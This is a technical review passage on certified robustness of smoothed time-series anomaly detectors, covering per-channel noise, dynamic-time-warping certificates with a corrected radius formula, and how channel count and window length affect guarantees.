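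This follows from the ordinary theorem by rescaling. Dividing each channel by its own noise level gives every channel noise of strength 1, so the theorem gives a ball of radius Φ⁻¹(p). Multiplying each channel by its noise level then turns the ball into the ellipsoid.

For instance, the pump's operator might add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the pressure readings and 1.0 to the temperature readings. If p is 0.99, the certificate covers a change of 0.47 to a single pressure reading or 2.33 to a single temperature reading. If the attacker changes both, each change must be smaller for the certificate to cover them.

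The theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) covers the same kind of noise but certifies only a ball, whose radius is the smallest noise level times Φ⁻¹(p). This is the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid. For the pump, its radius is 0.47, so it excludes most of the temperature changes that the ellipsoid certifies.

Summarizing an ellipsoidal certified region with a single number can hide how little protection it gives one channel. Eiras and colleagues compare regions by volume, and their measure for two channels is Φ⁻¹(p) times the geometric mean of the two noise levels. For the same p, levels of 0.25 and 1.0 score the same as two levels of 0.5, but the certificate allows only half as much change in the channel with the 0.25 level, which helps an attacker who controls that sensor. Eiras and colleagues also offer a stricter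 comparison, in which one certificate is better only if its region contains the whole of the other.

### Rescaling is also a choice of noise

Engineers often standardize sensor data before training, dividing each channel by its standard deviation. Adding equal noise to the standardized channels is the same as adding noise to each raw channel in proportion to its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 bar for the pump's pressure and 4 °C for its temperature. With σ = 0.5 on the standardized data, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar in pressure and 2 °C in temperature. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.6 then covers a change of up to 0.12 bar to one pressure reading or 2.4 °C to one temperature reading.

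So an operator who standardizes the data has already chosen a noise level for each channel, perhaps without noticing. If a valve position hardly ever moves in normal operation, its standard deviation is tiny, so the certified change in physical units is also tiny, and an attacker may find it easy to exceed. Radii from two papers also aren't comparable if the same data was scaled differently, even with the same norm and σ.

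### When the noise depends on the input

The ellipsoid proof, like the proof for a single σ, requires that the attacker's change not alter the noise. Fixed per-channel noise levels satisfy this requirement, including levels chosen from training data.

Hong and Hong train a small neural network that looks at each image and chooses the mean and variance of the noise for every pixel. They report that, at a certified accuracy of 20%, this raised the radius from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet. But their theorem assumes a given mean and variance, so it doesn't by itself cover a network that may choose different noise after the attacker has changed the image.

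For example, suppose a detector raises an alarm when a single reading is above 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +3 if the reading is above 1 and −3 otherwise. At a reading of 1.01, the noisy copies are centred on 4.01, nearly all of them trigger the alarm, and the formula gives a radius of about 4. If the attacker lowers the reading by 0.02, which is well within that radius, the mean of the noise switches to −3, the copies are centred on −2.01, and the alarm stops.

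If the network's output varied smoothly, the noise would change less abruptly, but the proof would still need a limit on how fast it can change. Sun and colleagues address this with a two-stage method that certifies that the chosen noise level stays constant near the input. Eiras and colleagues, who also choose noise for each test input, use a procedure that relies on a memory of earlier inputs, which they acknowledge is a major drawback.

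The same problem can arise in ordinary preprocessing. If a detector rescales each window by that window's own mean and spread, the operator should add the noise before rescaling. Otherwise, the noise's strength in physical units depends on the window, so the attacker can influence it.

### Noise only where the attacker can act

The extreme case of per-channel noise is to add none to channels the attacker can't change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, tests this on network traffic. Of the tests of unequal noise discussed here, it is the closest to anomaly detection, but its model is a supervised classifier. The classifier is a large language model that takes a description of each connection as input and was trained on labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic.

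The method adds noise only to controllable features, which a remote attacker sets directly, such as packet sizes, flags and port numbers. It leaves out features such as the number of bytes the server sends back. The three datasets are CIC-IDS-2018 (14 of 25 features controllable), HIKARI-2021 (25 of 82) and RT-IoT2022 (27 of 83). The table gives certified accuracy in percent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, with σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies. The third and fourth columns use the same model, trained with noise on the controllable features only. The last column uses a separate model trained with equal noise on all features.

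| Dataset | Language model | Noise on controllable features | Equal noise, same model | Equal noise, trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 76 | 4 | 57 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 68 | 22 | 64 |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 82 | 33 | 99 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3-8B | 4 | 5 | 67 |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 9 | 60 |

The largest gain over equal noise is 72 points, from 4% to 76%, but most of it comes from an uneven comparison, as the paper explains. The model had not been trained with noise on the other features, so it abstained on 68% of connections under equal noise, compared with 8% when only the controllable features were noisy. When the model used for equal noise is also trained with equal noise, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 shrinks to between 4 and 19 points. Equal noise does better on HIKARI-2021 with LLaMA3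 and on RT-IoT2022 with both models.

The results on RT-IoT2022 depend on how many noisy copies of each example are used in training. With four copies instead of two, certified accuracy rose to 76% and 69%, compared with 58% and 52% for the rival. But the same change lowered the result for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%. Each figure comes from 120 to 168 connections and a single training run, so small differences such as the 4 points may be due to chance.

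Another control suggests that the particular choice of features has little effect on certified accuracy. When the author certified the models trained on equal noise using noise on a random set of features of the same size, average certified accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for the controllable features. The choice does change what the certificate means, since a certificate for random features gives little assurance against this attacker.

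### What the narrower certificate leaves out

The guarantee holds only if every feature without noise stays unchanged. This is a strong condition because network features depend on one another. If the attacker sends more bytes, the overall rate of the connection may change too. The paper treats such rates as only indirectly controllable and leaves them out of the certificate. A real attack could therefore stay within the radius on the controllable features and still fall outside the guarantee.

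Adding a little noise to the remaining features would extend the certificate to small changes in them. The paper tried a noise level of 0.05 on these features, and certified accuracy changed by at most about 2 points. It certified only changes to controllable features, but with 200 noisy copies, the ellipsoid formula would also have allowed a change of up to about 0.09 in a single remaining feature.

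The certificate also doesn't cover some changes to features that do have noise added. A flag is either 0 or 1, so switching it is a change of size 1. With σ = 0.25 and 200 copies, no radius can exceed 0.46, so the certificate never covers a switched flag. The same would apply to on/off signals in a factory, such as the state of a pump or valve.

For anomaly detectors, the results without noisy training may be more relevant, because engineers often want to smooth an existing detector without retraining it. The paper also tested two kinds of decision-tree classifier trained without noise. Restricting the noise helped in three of six comparisons and hurt in the other three. For one of the classifiers, it raised certified accuracy from 3% to 74% on RT-IoT2022 but lowered it from 73% to 53% on CIC-IDS-2018.

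In the linear autoencoder, restricting the noise to the readings an attacker can reach increases the radii. Suppose the attacker can reach only half of the 50 readings, and the anomaly is spread evenly over all 50. Adding noise only to the reachable half roughly halves the variance of the noisy scores. Once the operator has reset the threshold to 3 above the new average for normal windows, the anomaly's radius rises from 0.78 to about 1.1 and the normal window's from 0.63 to about 0.9. Both radii now apply only to attacks on those 25 readings, so the operator has to be sure that the attacker can't reach the others.

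## Can a certificate cover shifts and stretches in time?

The certificates discussed so far compare the original and altered windows step by step, so a copy that runs one step late can count as a large change. Dynamic time warping (DTW) distance aligns two series in time before comparing them. Liu and colleagues convert the ℓ2 radius of a smoothed detector into a DTW radius, but the converted certificate covers delays only in windows where a delay hardly changes the readings. Their published formula also gives radii that are too large.

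### Matching readings before comparing them

Suppose the pump's pressure readings over six steps are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. An attacker delays the spike by one step and raises it slightly, which gives 0, 0, 0, 1.1, 0, 0. The ℓ2 distance between the two series is √(1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.49. Adding 0.6 to all six original readings gives almost the same distance, even though it would mean the pump is running at a different pressure.

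DTW distance can compare readings taken at different times. It does this by aligning the two series. An alignment is a list of pairs, each containing one time step from each series. The first pair contains both first steps, the last pair contains both last steps, and one or both series advance by a single step from each pair to the next. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between paired readings, using the alignment that makes this sum smallest. For the two pressure series, that alignment has seven pairs.

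| Original step | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Original reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only difference left is the 0.1 between the two spikes, so the DTW distance is 0.1. (Liu's definition allows exactly T pairs, which read literally permits only the step-by-step comparison, but the method clearly assumes longer alignments.)

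A computer finds the best alignment by filling a table with one cell for every pair of steps. If Cᵢⱼ is the lowest cost of aligning the first i steps of x with the first j steps of x′, then

Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² + min(Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ, Cᵢ,ⱼ₋₁, Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁),

and the distance is the square root of the last cell. With several channels, all of them follow the same alignment.

ℓ2 distance compares two series step by step, which is one of the alignments DTW can choose, so DTW distance is never larger than ℓ2 distance. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) prove in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* that an attacker with a DTW budget can reach every series within the same ℓ2 budget, and others. A DTW certificate is therefore harder to obtain than an ℓ2 certificate with the same radius. They also argue that ℓ2 is a poor measure of similarity for time series. In their experiments,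 some ℓ2 attacks on classifiers moved a series further than the distance between two series from different classes.

### The Keogh lower bound

To certify a DTW radius, the operator needs a lower bound on the DTW distance between two series that are far apart in ℓ2. Liu and colleagues use the Keogh lower bound, which was developed to avoid computing DTW in full. It assumes that only readings at most w steps apart may be paired, a limit called the band.

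For each step i, the upper envelope Uᵢ is the largest reading of x between steps i − w and i + w, and the lower envelope Lᵢ is the smallest. Inside the band, x′ᵢ can be paired only with readings between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. If x′ᵢ lies outside this range, it differs from any reading it is paired with by at least its distance to the range. The Keogh bound is the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances.

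With w = 1, the upper envelope of the pressure series is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the lower envelope is 0 throughout. The altered series leaves the envelope only at step 4, by 0.1, so the bound is 0.1, which is also the true distance.

If the attacker delays the spike by two steps, the unrestricted DTW distance is still 0.1. But with a band of one step, the spikes can't be matched, and the distance is 1.49 again. Under a certificate based on the Keogh bound, only warping inside the band counts as small. Liu and colleagues use w = 4 by default, so a five-step delay may count as a large change.

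### Converting the radius

The method smooths the anomaly score with Gaussian noise and takes the median, which gives an ℓ2 radius r. It then looks for a DTW radius e such that every window within e of x in DTW is also within r of x in ℓ2. The ℓ2 certificate already covers those windows, so the decision can't change for any of them.

The conversion depends on how much room the envelope leaves around the window. The slack at step i is the larger of Uᵢ − xᵢ and xᵢ − Lᵢ, which is the furthest the reading can move without leaving the envelope. Let R be the square root of the sum of all squared slacks, and M the largest slack at a single step. (With several channels, the slack at a step is the ℓ2 length of the channels' slacks.)

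If r is at most R, an altered window can lie outside the certified ℓ2 ball and still be inside the envelope. The Keogh bound is then 0, so the DTW radius is 0 as well. If r is larger than R, the published radius is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

For a window of 50 steps with one channel and a slack of 0.1 at every step, R = 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71. With r = 1.23, the most that 1,000 noisy copies allow at σ = 0.5, the formula gives a radius e ≈ 0.91. If the slack is 0.2 per step, R is 1.41 and the radius is zero. The radius is also zero for 25 channels with a slack of 0.1 each, since R is then 3.54.

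### The published formula is too generous

The proof relies on identifying the altered window that gets beyond ℓ2 distance r while leaving the envelope as little as possible. It wrongly assumes that this window uses up the slack at every step and puts all the excess at the step with the most slack. Spreading the excess over all steps reaches the same distance with a smaller Keogh bound. Going past the envelope by d at a step with slack Δ adds 2Δd + d² to the squared ℓ2 distance but only d² to the squared Keogh bound, so for the same Keogh bound, small excesses at many steps add more distance than a large excess at one.

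The correct radius follows from the triangle inequality. Each reading moves by at most its slack plus its excess, so the ℓ2 distance is at most R plus the Keogh bound, and therefore at most R plus the DTW distance. Every window with a DTW distance below

e = r − R

is thus within the ℓ2 ball. In the example this gives 0.52 instead of 0.91.

A counterexample shows that the larger radius is wrong. Suppose the original window alternates between 0 and 0.1, which gives a slack of 0.1 at every step, and the altered window alternates between 0.175 and −0.075. Every reading changes by 0.175, so the ℓ2 distance is 1.24, just outside the certified ball. Shifting the alignment by one step pairs 0.175 with 0.1 and −0.075 with 0. Including the two ends, the DTW distance is then at most 0.58, well inside the claimed radius of 0.91. If the base detector has a flat boundary between the two windows, the smoothed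 decision flips. The example also shows that r − R is close to the best possible here, because the true radius for such a detector lies between 0.52 and 0.58.

The two formulas agree only when a single step has all the slack or when both give zero. Otherwise the published radius is too large, by a factor of up to √50 ≈ 7 for a 50-step window. The error is worst when r is only slightly larger than R.

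The choice between the formulas doesn't affect detection scores or the share of windows with a radius above zero. But the average radii Liu and colleagues report are probably too high if their code uses the published formula. Their certified F1 of about 0.5 on SMAP at a radius of 0.2 may hold only at a smaller radius, possibly as small as 0.03. Recomputing the radii would need no new noisy copies, because r and R are already known.

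An appendix gives another formula for general norms, which subtracts only the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the envelope. If any reading is at the top or bottom of its envelope, that radius is zero and the formula returns r itself. In the alternating example it would give 1.23, which is even further from the true value.

### Which delays can it cover?

Converting an ℓ2 certificate into a dynamic time warping (DTW) certificate protects no additional inputs, because every window the DTW certificate covers was already inside the ℓ2 ball. The operator can use the conversion to see what combinations of warping and changes in the readings the existing certificate covers.

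The radius is usually zero for a window with a spike. Suppose the pressure is constant over 50 steps except for one spike of height h in the middle. With a band of four steps, the spike gives a slack of h to nine steps, so R = 3h. Since r can't exceed 1.23 at the default settings, the radius is zero for any spike taller than 0.41.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a tighter lower bound on DTW distance could give stronger guarantees, but it would hardly help with this window. Stretching the spike over nine steps leaves the DTW distance at zero, because all nine readings can be paired with the original spike, but it changes eight readings by h, an ℓ2 change of 2.83h. For spikes taller than about 0.43, this warped copy lies outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.23, so no conversion of that ball can give a positive DTW radius. Sudden spikes are common faults, so the certificate is likely to fail on many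 of the anomalies whose detection an operator most wants to protect.

An operator may not always want a certificate that covers time warping. A positive DTW radius implies that the detector makes the same decision for every warped copy within the band. If a valve that opens three steps late is itself a fault, a detector whose decision stays the same under three-step delays will miss it.

### Results on eight datasets

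Liu and colleagues tested the certificate with three detectors on eight datasets, using 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5, windows of 50 steps and a band of four steps. The table shows three of the datasets. The radii come from the published formula.

| Dataset (channels) | Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after | Mean DTW radius | Share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP (25) | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51% |
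| SMAP (25) | TimesNet | 0.783 | 0.910 | 0.039 | 51% |
| SMAP (25) | DeepSVDDTS | 0.694 | 0.719 | 0.052 | 54% |
| WATER (9) | COUTA | 0.515 | 0.598 | 0.070 | 95% |
| WATER (9) | TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 99% |
| WATER (9) | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99% |
| UCR-1 (1) | COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |
| UCR-1 (1) | TimesNet | 0.886 | 0.845 | 0.011 | 25% |
| UCR-1 (1) | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 0.351 | 75% |

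The radii are small. On WATER, DeepSVDDTS has a mean radius of 0.189, which covers a constant offset of about 0.009 in each of the window's 450 readings, or a change of 0.189 to a single reading.

The slack R depends only on the data and the band, so differences between detectors on the same dataset must come from the ℓ2 radius r. On UCR-1, r must often be much smaller for TimesNet than for DeepSVDDTS. On SMAP, the three detectors certify nearly the same share of windows, which suggests that slack is the main obstacle there. If r is at most 1.23, a SMAP window can have a positive certified radius only if its root-mean-square slack per reading is below about 0.035, so the certified half must be windows whose readings barely change within four steps.

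Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results on SMAP and on SWAN, which has 38 channels, to the number of channels and the variance of the data. This can't fully explain the SWAN results, because on the same data DeepSVDDTS had a positive radius on 71% of its windows, compared with only 11% for TimesNet and 15% for COUTA.

A wider band covers longer delays but increases the slack. For COUTA on SMD, a set of server measurements, widening the band from 2 to 4 to 10 steps lowered the mean radius from 0.090 to 0.083 to 0.074. The share of windows with a radius above zero fell from 83% to 78% to 71%. These drops are modest given that the widest band covers delays five times as long as the narrowest, at least for windows quiet enough to be certified.

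### Is the DTW-certified detector harder to attack?

The F1 score in the band experiment was 0.624 for all three bands because the band is used only after the detector has made its decision. The whole conversion from an ℓ2 radius to a DTW radius also happens after that decision, so it doesn't change which alarms the detector raises.

It is therefore surprising that Liu and colleagues report much better results under attack for their "DTW-certified defense" than for an "ℓp-norm certified defense". They used COUTA and gave the attacker a DTW budget of 1.0. The table shows F1 scores.

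| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | ℓp-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The attack from Belkhouja and colleagues picks a random alignment, then uses gradients to change the model's output while keeping the altered series close to the original along that alignment. The DTW distance is the minimum over all alignments, so it can't exceed the distance along the chosen one. The attack therefore stays within its budget without recomputing the best alignment at every iteration. Different random alignments lead to different altered series.

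The advantage over the ℓp defence is not covered by any certificate, because the budget of 1.0 exceeds the largest radius for any window in these four datasets, which was 0.534. COUTA's mean radii are much smaller, ranging from 0.022 to 0.232 in the main results (the text gives an average of 0.5, which doesn't match). The results are therefore empirical, like those of an uncertified defence.

The two defences must differ in something other than the distance measure. The ℓp baseline is the method of Cohen and colleagues, which votes on classes, and a vote at a fixed threshold makes the same decisions as a median. With the same noise, denoiser and threshold, the two columns should therefore be nearly identical. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the baseline may have used the mean of the scores, which is how the appendix describes ordinary smoothing, or it may have lacked the denoiser.

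Some of the gap may also come from differences between training runs. COUTA's F1 on SMD without defence or attack is 0.575 in this experiment and 0.675 in the main results. That 10-point difference is larger than the DTW-certified defence's 7-point lead over the baseline on SMD.

The largest advantage, 18.7 points on UCR-1, is harder to attribute to chance. But smoothing raised COUTA's F1 on this dataset to 0.949 without an attack, and the score under attack was almost the same, at 0.948. The baseline's score without an attack is missing, so its F1 of 0.761 under attack could mean that the attack succeeded more often or that the baseline was a worse detector from the start. A useful comparison would hold the percentile, denoiser and noise level fixed, but that would leave no difference between the two methods to test.

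### Radii above the sampling ceiling

Some of the reported radii are larger than can be proved with 1,000 noisy copies. The faulty conversion can't be the cause, because even the published formula never returns a DTW radius larger than r.

The mismatch affects 6 of the 39 combinations of detector, dataset and noise level in the main results and the noise experiment. Liu and colleagues don't explain it. If the code computed r without the full allowance for sampling error, other radii could also be too large, and some windows counted as certified might not be. This would matter most for DeepSVDDTS, whose high share on SWAN comes from one of the affected runs.

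### Smoothing the delay itself

The conversion works poorly because it starts from noise on the readings. An alternative is to smooth over random versions of the transformation that the attacker may use, as *TSS* (2020) does for images. Rotating a picture or changing its brightness alters many pixels at once, which makes the ℓp size so large that ordinary smoothing is useless. *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) generalizes smoothing to arbitrary transformations and applies it to a time-series classifier for cars. It combines smoothing with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. According to its abstract, the method resisted disturbances typical of time series better than standard conformal predictors did.

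The classifier proof applies directly to an anomaly detector when the attack is a simple delay. Suppose the operator draws random delays from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three steps, scores the window at each delayed position, and takes a majority vote. The operator can interpolate readings between time steps. An attacker who delays the whole recording by t steps moves the centre of this distribution by t. If a share p of the positions gives the majority decision, no whole-step delay shorter than 3Φ⁻¹(p) steps can change that decision. With 1,000 unanimous votes, this limit is about 7.4 steps at 99.9% confidence.

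This guarantee doesn't depend on how much the readings change, so a tall spike is no harder to protect than a slow drift, as long as the detector recognizes it at different positions in the window. But the guarantee only covers shifts that delay every channel by the same amount, with no stretching or altered values. The vote also needs readings from after the window, so the alarm would come several steps later.

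### Other ways to measure a change in a series

DTW distance ignores how long a delay is, up to the width of the band. Wasserstein distance takes the length into account. It treats a series as an amount of material spread over time and measures how much must move and how far. For series with one channel, it is

Σᵢ |Σⱼ≤ᵢ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)|.

Delaying a spike of height 1 by one step is a change of size 1, and delaying it by four steps is a change of size 4. In the ℓ2 norm, both changes have size 1.41.

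Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, tested an existing certificate for the Wasserstein distance on classifiers of heart recordings. The certificate adds Laplace noise to the plan for moving the material and requires each series to have nonnegative readings that sum to 1. The fixed sum would be awkward for a detector that has to notice a change in the overall level.

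Their results were weak. With a noise parameter of 0.01, certified accuracy could reach 100% only for radii below about 0.01. With the 100 noisy copies they used, their condition can certify a radius of at most 0.0093 at 99.9% confidence. In a second test with more noise, smoothing gave little protection against attacks of size 0.06, even though the altered recordings were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

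In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) instead limit the change in summary statistics of the series. They also let the attacker apply polynomial transformations to the readings, which can produce more altered series than adding a perturbation can. Their certificate for classifiers extends an earlier method based on random noise and bounds how much these statistics change. The choice of statistics matters because shuffling the readings in a window leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged, so a guarantee stated only in those two numbers would force the detector to ignore the order of events.

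In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) study a different kind of time shift, in which a forecaster predicts the next readings, receives some of them, and predicts again from the longer series. If an attacker has manipulated a new reading, the later forecasts may change sharply. Yoon and colleagues add noise only to the new readings and average the resulting forecasts. They prove that the distribution of each later forecast then moves by at most a constant times the gap between the new readings and the forecaster's earlier prediction of them.

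They tested this on DeepAR, a neural forecaster, by multiplying one new reading by factors between 0.1 and 10. When the change to the reading was large, smoothing often made the forecasts significantly more consistent.

This could be useful for detectors that score forecast errors, because a manipulated reading can distort the next forecast and hide a fault that follows. If the manipulation can move a forecast by at most 0.3, it cannot suppress an alarm whose forecast error is more than 0.3 above the threshold. But the theorem guarantees only that some constant exists, so the operator would have to calculate a usable value for their forecaster before certifying any alarm.

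## How do the number of channels and the window length change the guarantee?

The certified ℓ2 radius of a smoothed detector is σΦ⁻¹(v), where v is the share of noisy copies that give the majority decision. The formula does not contain the number of channels C or the window length T, because the proof reduces every attack to a shift along one direction, and the noise along that direction has standard deviation σ regardless of the input's dimension.

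In practice, adding readings changes the guarantee. Each extra reading can add noise to the score, which changes v, and a fixed ℓ2 radius allows less change per reading in a larger window. Extra channels can help or hurt, depending mostly on how many of them show the anomaly.

### One faulty sensor among 25

The linear autoencoder from earlier sections gives an anomaly a radius of

(a² − m)/√(2σ²q + 4a²),

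where a is the length of its residual, m is the margin between the threshold and the average noisy score of a normal window, and q is the number of discarded directions. With one channel, 50 time steps and σ = 0.5, the values a = 3, m = 3 and q = 45 gave 0.78.

Now suppose there are 25 such channels and only one shows the fault. The residual still has length 3, but q rises to 1,125, and the radius falls to 6/√598.5 ≈ 0.25. The radius is smaller because the noise on the 24 healthy sensors makes the total score vary more.

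If all 25 channels show the fault equally, a² rises to 225. With the margin also multiplied by 25, the radius is 150/√1462.5 ≈ 3.9, five times the single-channel value.

| Channels | Fault in one channel (m = 3) | Normal window (m = 3) | Fault in every channel (m = 3 per channel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.35 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 3.92 |
| 55 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 5.82 |

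These figures assume the operator knows v exactly. At the fixed margin of 3, the false-alarm radius of a normal window also shrinks. With 25 channels, the operator would have to raise the margin to 15 to bring that radius back to 0.63. The detector would then miss a fault in one channel, which adds only 9 to the score. At that margin, a fault has to appear in four of the 25 channels before its radius returns to about 0.78.

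The loss is smaller if the detector scores each channel separately and uses the largest score, as GDN does with its forecast errors. Noise on the healthy channels then doesn't add up, and the operator only has to set the threshold above the largest of their scores. If normal windows again have a radius of 0.63, a rough calculation gives a radius of about 0.3 for the single-channel fault.

### When extra readings allow more noise

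With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, no radius can exceed 1.23, so the operator can't certify the 3.9 in the table without using more noise. In the similar case of images, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive for a larger image, but point out that a larger image also stays recognizable under stronger noise.

The proof compares two versions of an image that differ only in resolution. If a classifier first averages every 2 × 2 block of pixels in the larger image, independent noise of strength 2σ on the pixels becomes noise of strength σ on the averages. The votes are therefore the same as for the smaller image with noise σ, and the certified radius is twice as large.

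The same method works when 25 sensors show the same fault. If the detector averages them before scoring, the operator can use σ = 2.5 instead of 0.5 and get the same votes as with a single channel, but five times the radius. With 1,000 copies of the signal, the typical radius would be about 3.4. However, a fault in only one sensor would nearly disappear, because averaging over 25 sensors shrinks its residual from 3 to 0.12.

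The image argument relies on neighbouring pixels containing mostly the same information. It therefore applies to sensors only to the extent that their measurements overlap, and a pump's pressure, temperature and valve position don't repeat each other the way pixels do.

Window length works in much the same way. If T doubles because the sensors record twice as often, a fault covers twice as many readings, as in a sharper image. If it doubles because the window covers a longer period, a brief fault stays the same size while the noise accumulates. For a fault with a residual of length 3 in one channel, lengthening the window from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 steps lowers the linear autoencoder's radius from 0.94 to 0.78, 0.67 and 0.53. (This assumes that it always discards nine tenths of the directions.)

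### How much change per sensor?

If an attacker changes every reading in a window of T time steps and C channels by the same amount s, the total ℓ2 change is s√(TC). A radius r therefore covers such changes up to r/√(TC) per reading. With 50 time steps and r = 1.23, that limit is 0.17 for one channel, 0.035 for 25 and 0.023 for 55.

In the example where all 25 channels show the fault, the radius is 3.9, five times the single-channel radius of 0.78. But the window is also larger, so both radii cover the same 0.11 per reading. When only one of the 25 channels shows the fault, the per-reading limit falls from 0.11 to 0.007.

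If an attacker can reach only k channels, the limit per reading is r/√(Tk), which is 0.17 when k = 1 and r = 1.23. Channels the attacker can't reach affect this limit only if they change r.

Other noise distributions can't improve these limits much, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. Write d for the number of readings, T × C. For an ℓp norm with p above 2, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of

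σΦ⁻¹(v)/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

As p tends to infinity, this becomes r/√d, the limit per reading above. Their first theorem covers any continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across readings and symmetric around zero, with variance σ². For two possible decisions, it shows that the vote share alone can't justify a radius above

σ/(√(2(1 − v)) · d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all d readings. If the attacker raises each reading by s, the sum rises by ds, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. So a change on the order of σ/√d per reading is enough to flip the decision, whatever the exact shape of the noise.

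For a SMAP window with 1,250 readings, σ = 0.5 and v = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies changes of up to 0.033 per reading. By the theorem, no other noise of this kind can certify more than 0.10 per reading.

This upper limit becomes loose when the vote is almost unanimous, so Kumar and colleagues prove a second limit for generalized Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise, with uniform noise as a limiting case. For two decisions, the second limit replaces 1/√(2(1 − v)) with 4√(ln(1/(1 − v))). The theorem requires the smaller vote share to be above e^(−d/4), which excludes almost nothing when d is 1,250. At v = 0.9999, the new limit is about 3.3 times the Gaussian radius.

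Uniform noise between −τ and τ does worse. Its ℓp radius stays below 2τ/d^(1 − 1/p) even if every noisy copy agrees, so the limit per reading falls in proportion to 1/d instead of 1/√d. For the SMAP window and τ = 1, the limit per reading is 0.0016, which is consistent with the 0.0011 calculated earlier for 1,000 copies.

These theorems limit what the vote share can prove for every possible detector, so a particular detector may well withstand larger changes. They don't cover noise that is correlated or varies in strength across channels. They also assume a fixed σ. If σ can grow in proportion to √d, as it did for the averaged sensors, the limit per reading doesn't have to shrink.

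### Do more channels lower the measured radii?

Liu and colleagues attribute their weak results on SMAP and SWAN partly to the number of channels. The table lists the channel count and their mean radius at σ = 0.5 for all eight datasets. Extra channels add envelope slack, so these DTW radii should tend to fall as the channel count rises, even if the ℓ2 radii don't.

| Dataset | Channels | COUTA | TimesNet | DeepSVDDTS |
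|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR-1 | 1 | 0.177 | 0.011 | 0.351 |
| UCR-2 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| WATER | 9 | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
| SMAP | 25 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| SMD | 25 | 0.083 | 0.032 | 0.255 |
| CREDITCARD | 29 | 0.232 | 0.028 | 0.105 |
| SWAN | 38 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.227 |
| MSL | 55 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.123 |

The radius shows no visible trend with the number of channels. The rank correlation between the two would be −1 if more channels always meant a smaller radius, but it is −0.08 for COUTA, 0.10 for TimesNet and −0.02 for DeepSVDDTS. COUTA's radius is eight times as large on UCR-1 as on UCR-2, although both datasets have one channel, and its largest radius is on a dataset with 29 channels.

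This doesn't show that extra channels are harmless, because there are only eight datasets and they differ in much more than channel count. On the credit-card data, for instance, COUTA certified 99.86% of the windows. With 1,000 noisy copies, that is possible only if the root-mean-square slack per reading is below about 0.032 in those windows. Successive card transactions should normally differ by more than that, so a few extreme values may have squeezed the ordinary ones close together when the data were scaled.

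### Longer windows on the same data

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Liu and colleagues varied the window length for COUTA on the SMD dataset and kept the channels, noise level and band (four steps) the same. The last column shows the mean radius divided by the certified share, which is the average radius of the certified windows.

| Window length T | F1 before smoothing | F1 after | Mean DTW radius | Share above zero | Mean radius of those |
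|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.671 | 0.085 | 92.6% | 0.092 |
| 50 | 0.675 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 78.0% | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.656 | 0.447 | 0.119 | 71.5% | 0.166 |
| 200 | 0.681 | 0.440 | 0.050 | 41.1% | 0.122 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that longer windows generally improve detection but reduce the certified radius, because noise has more impact in higher dimensions. However, longer windows improve detection only for the unsmoothed detector. After smoothing, F1 falls from 0.671 to 0.440 as the window grows.

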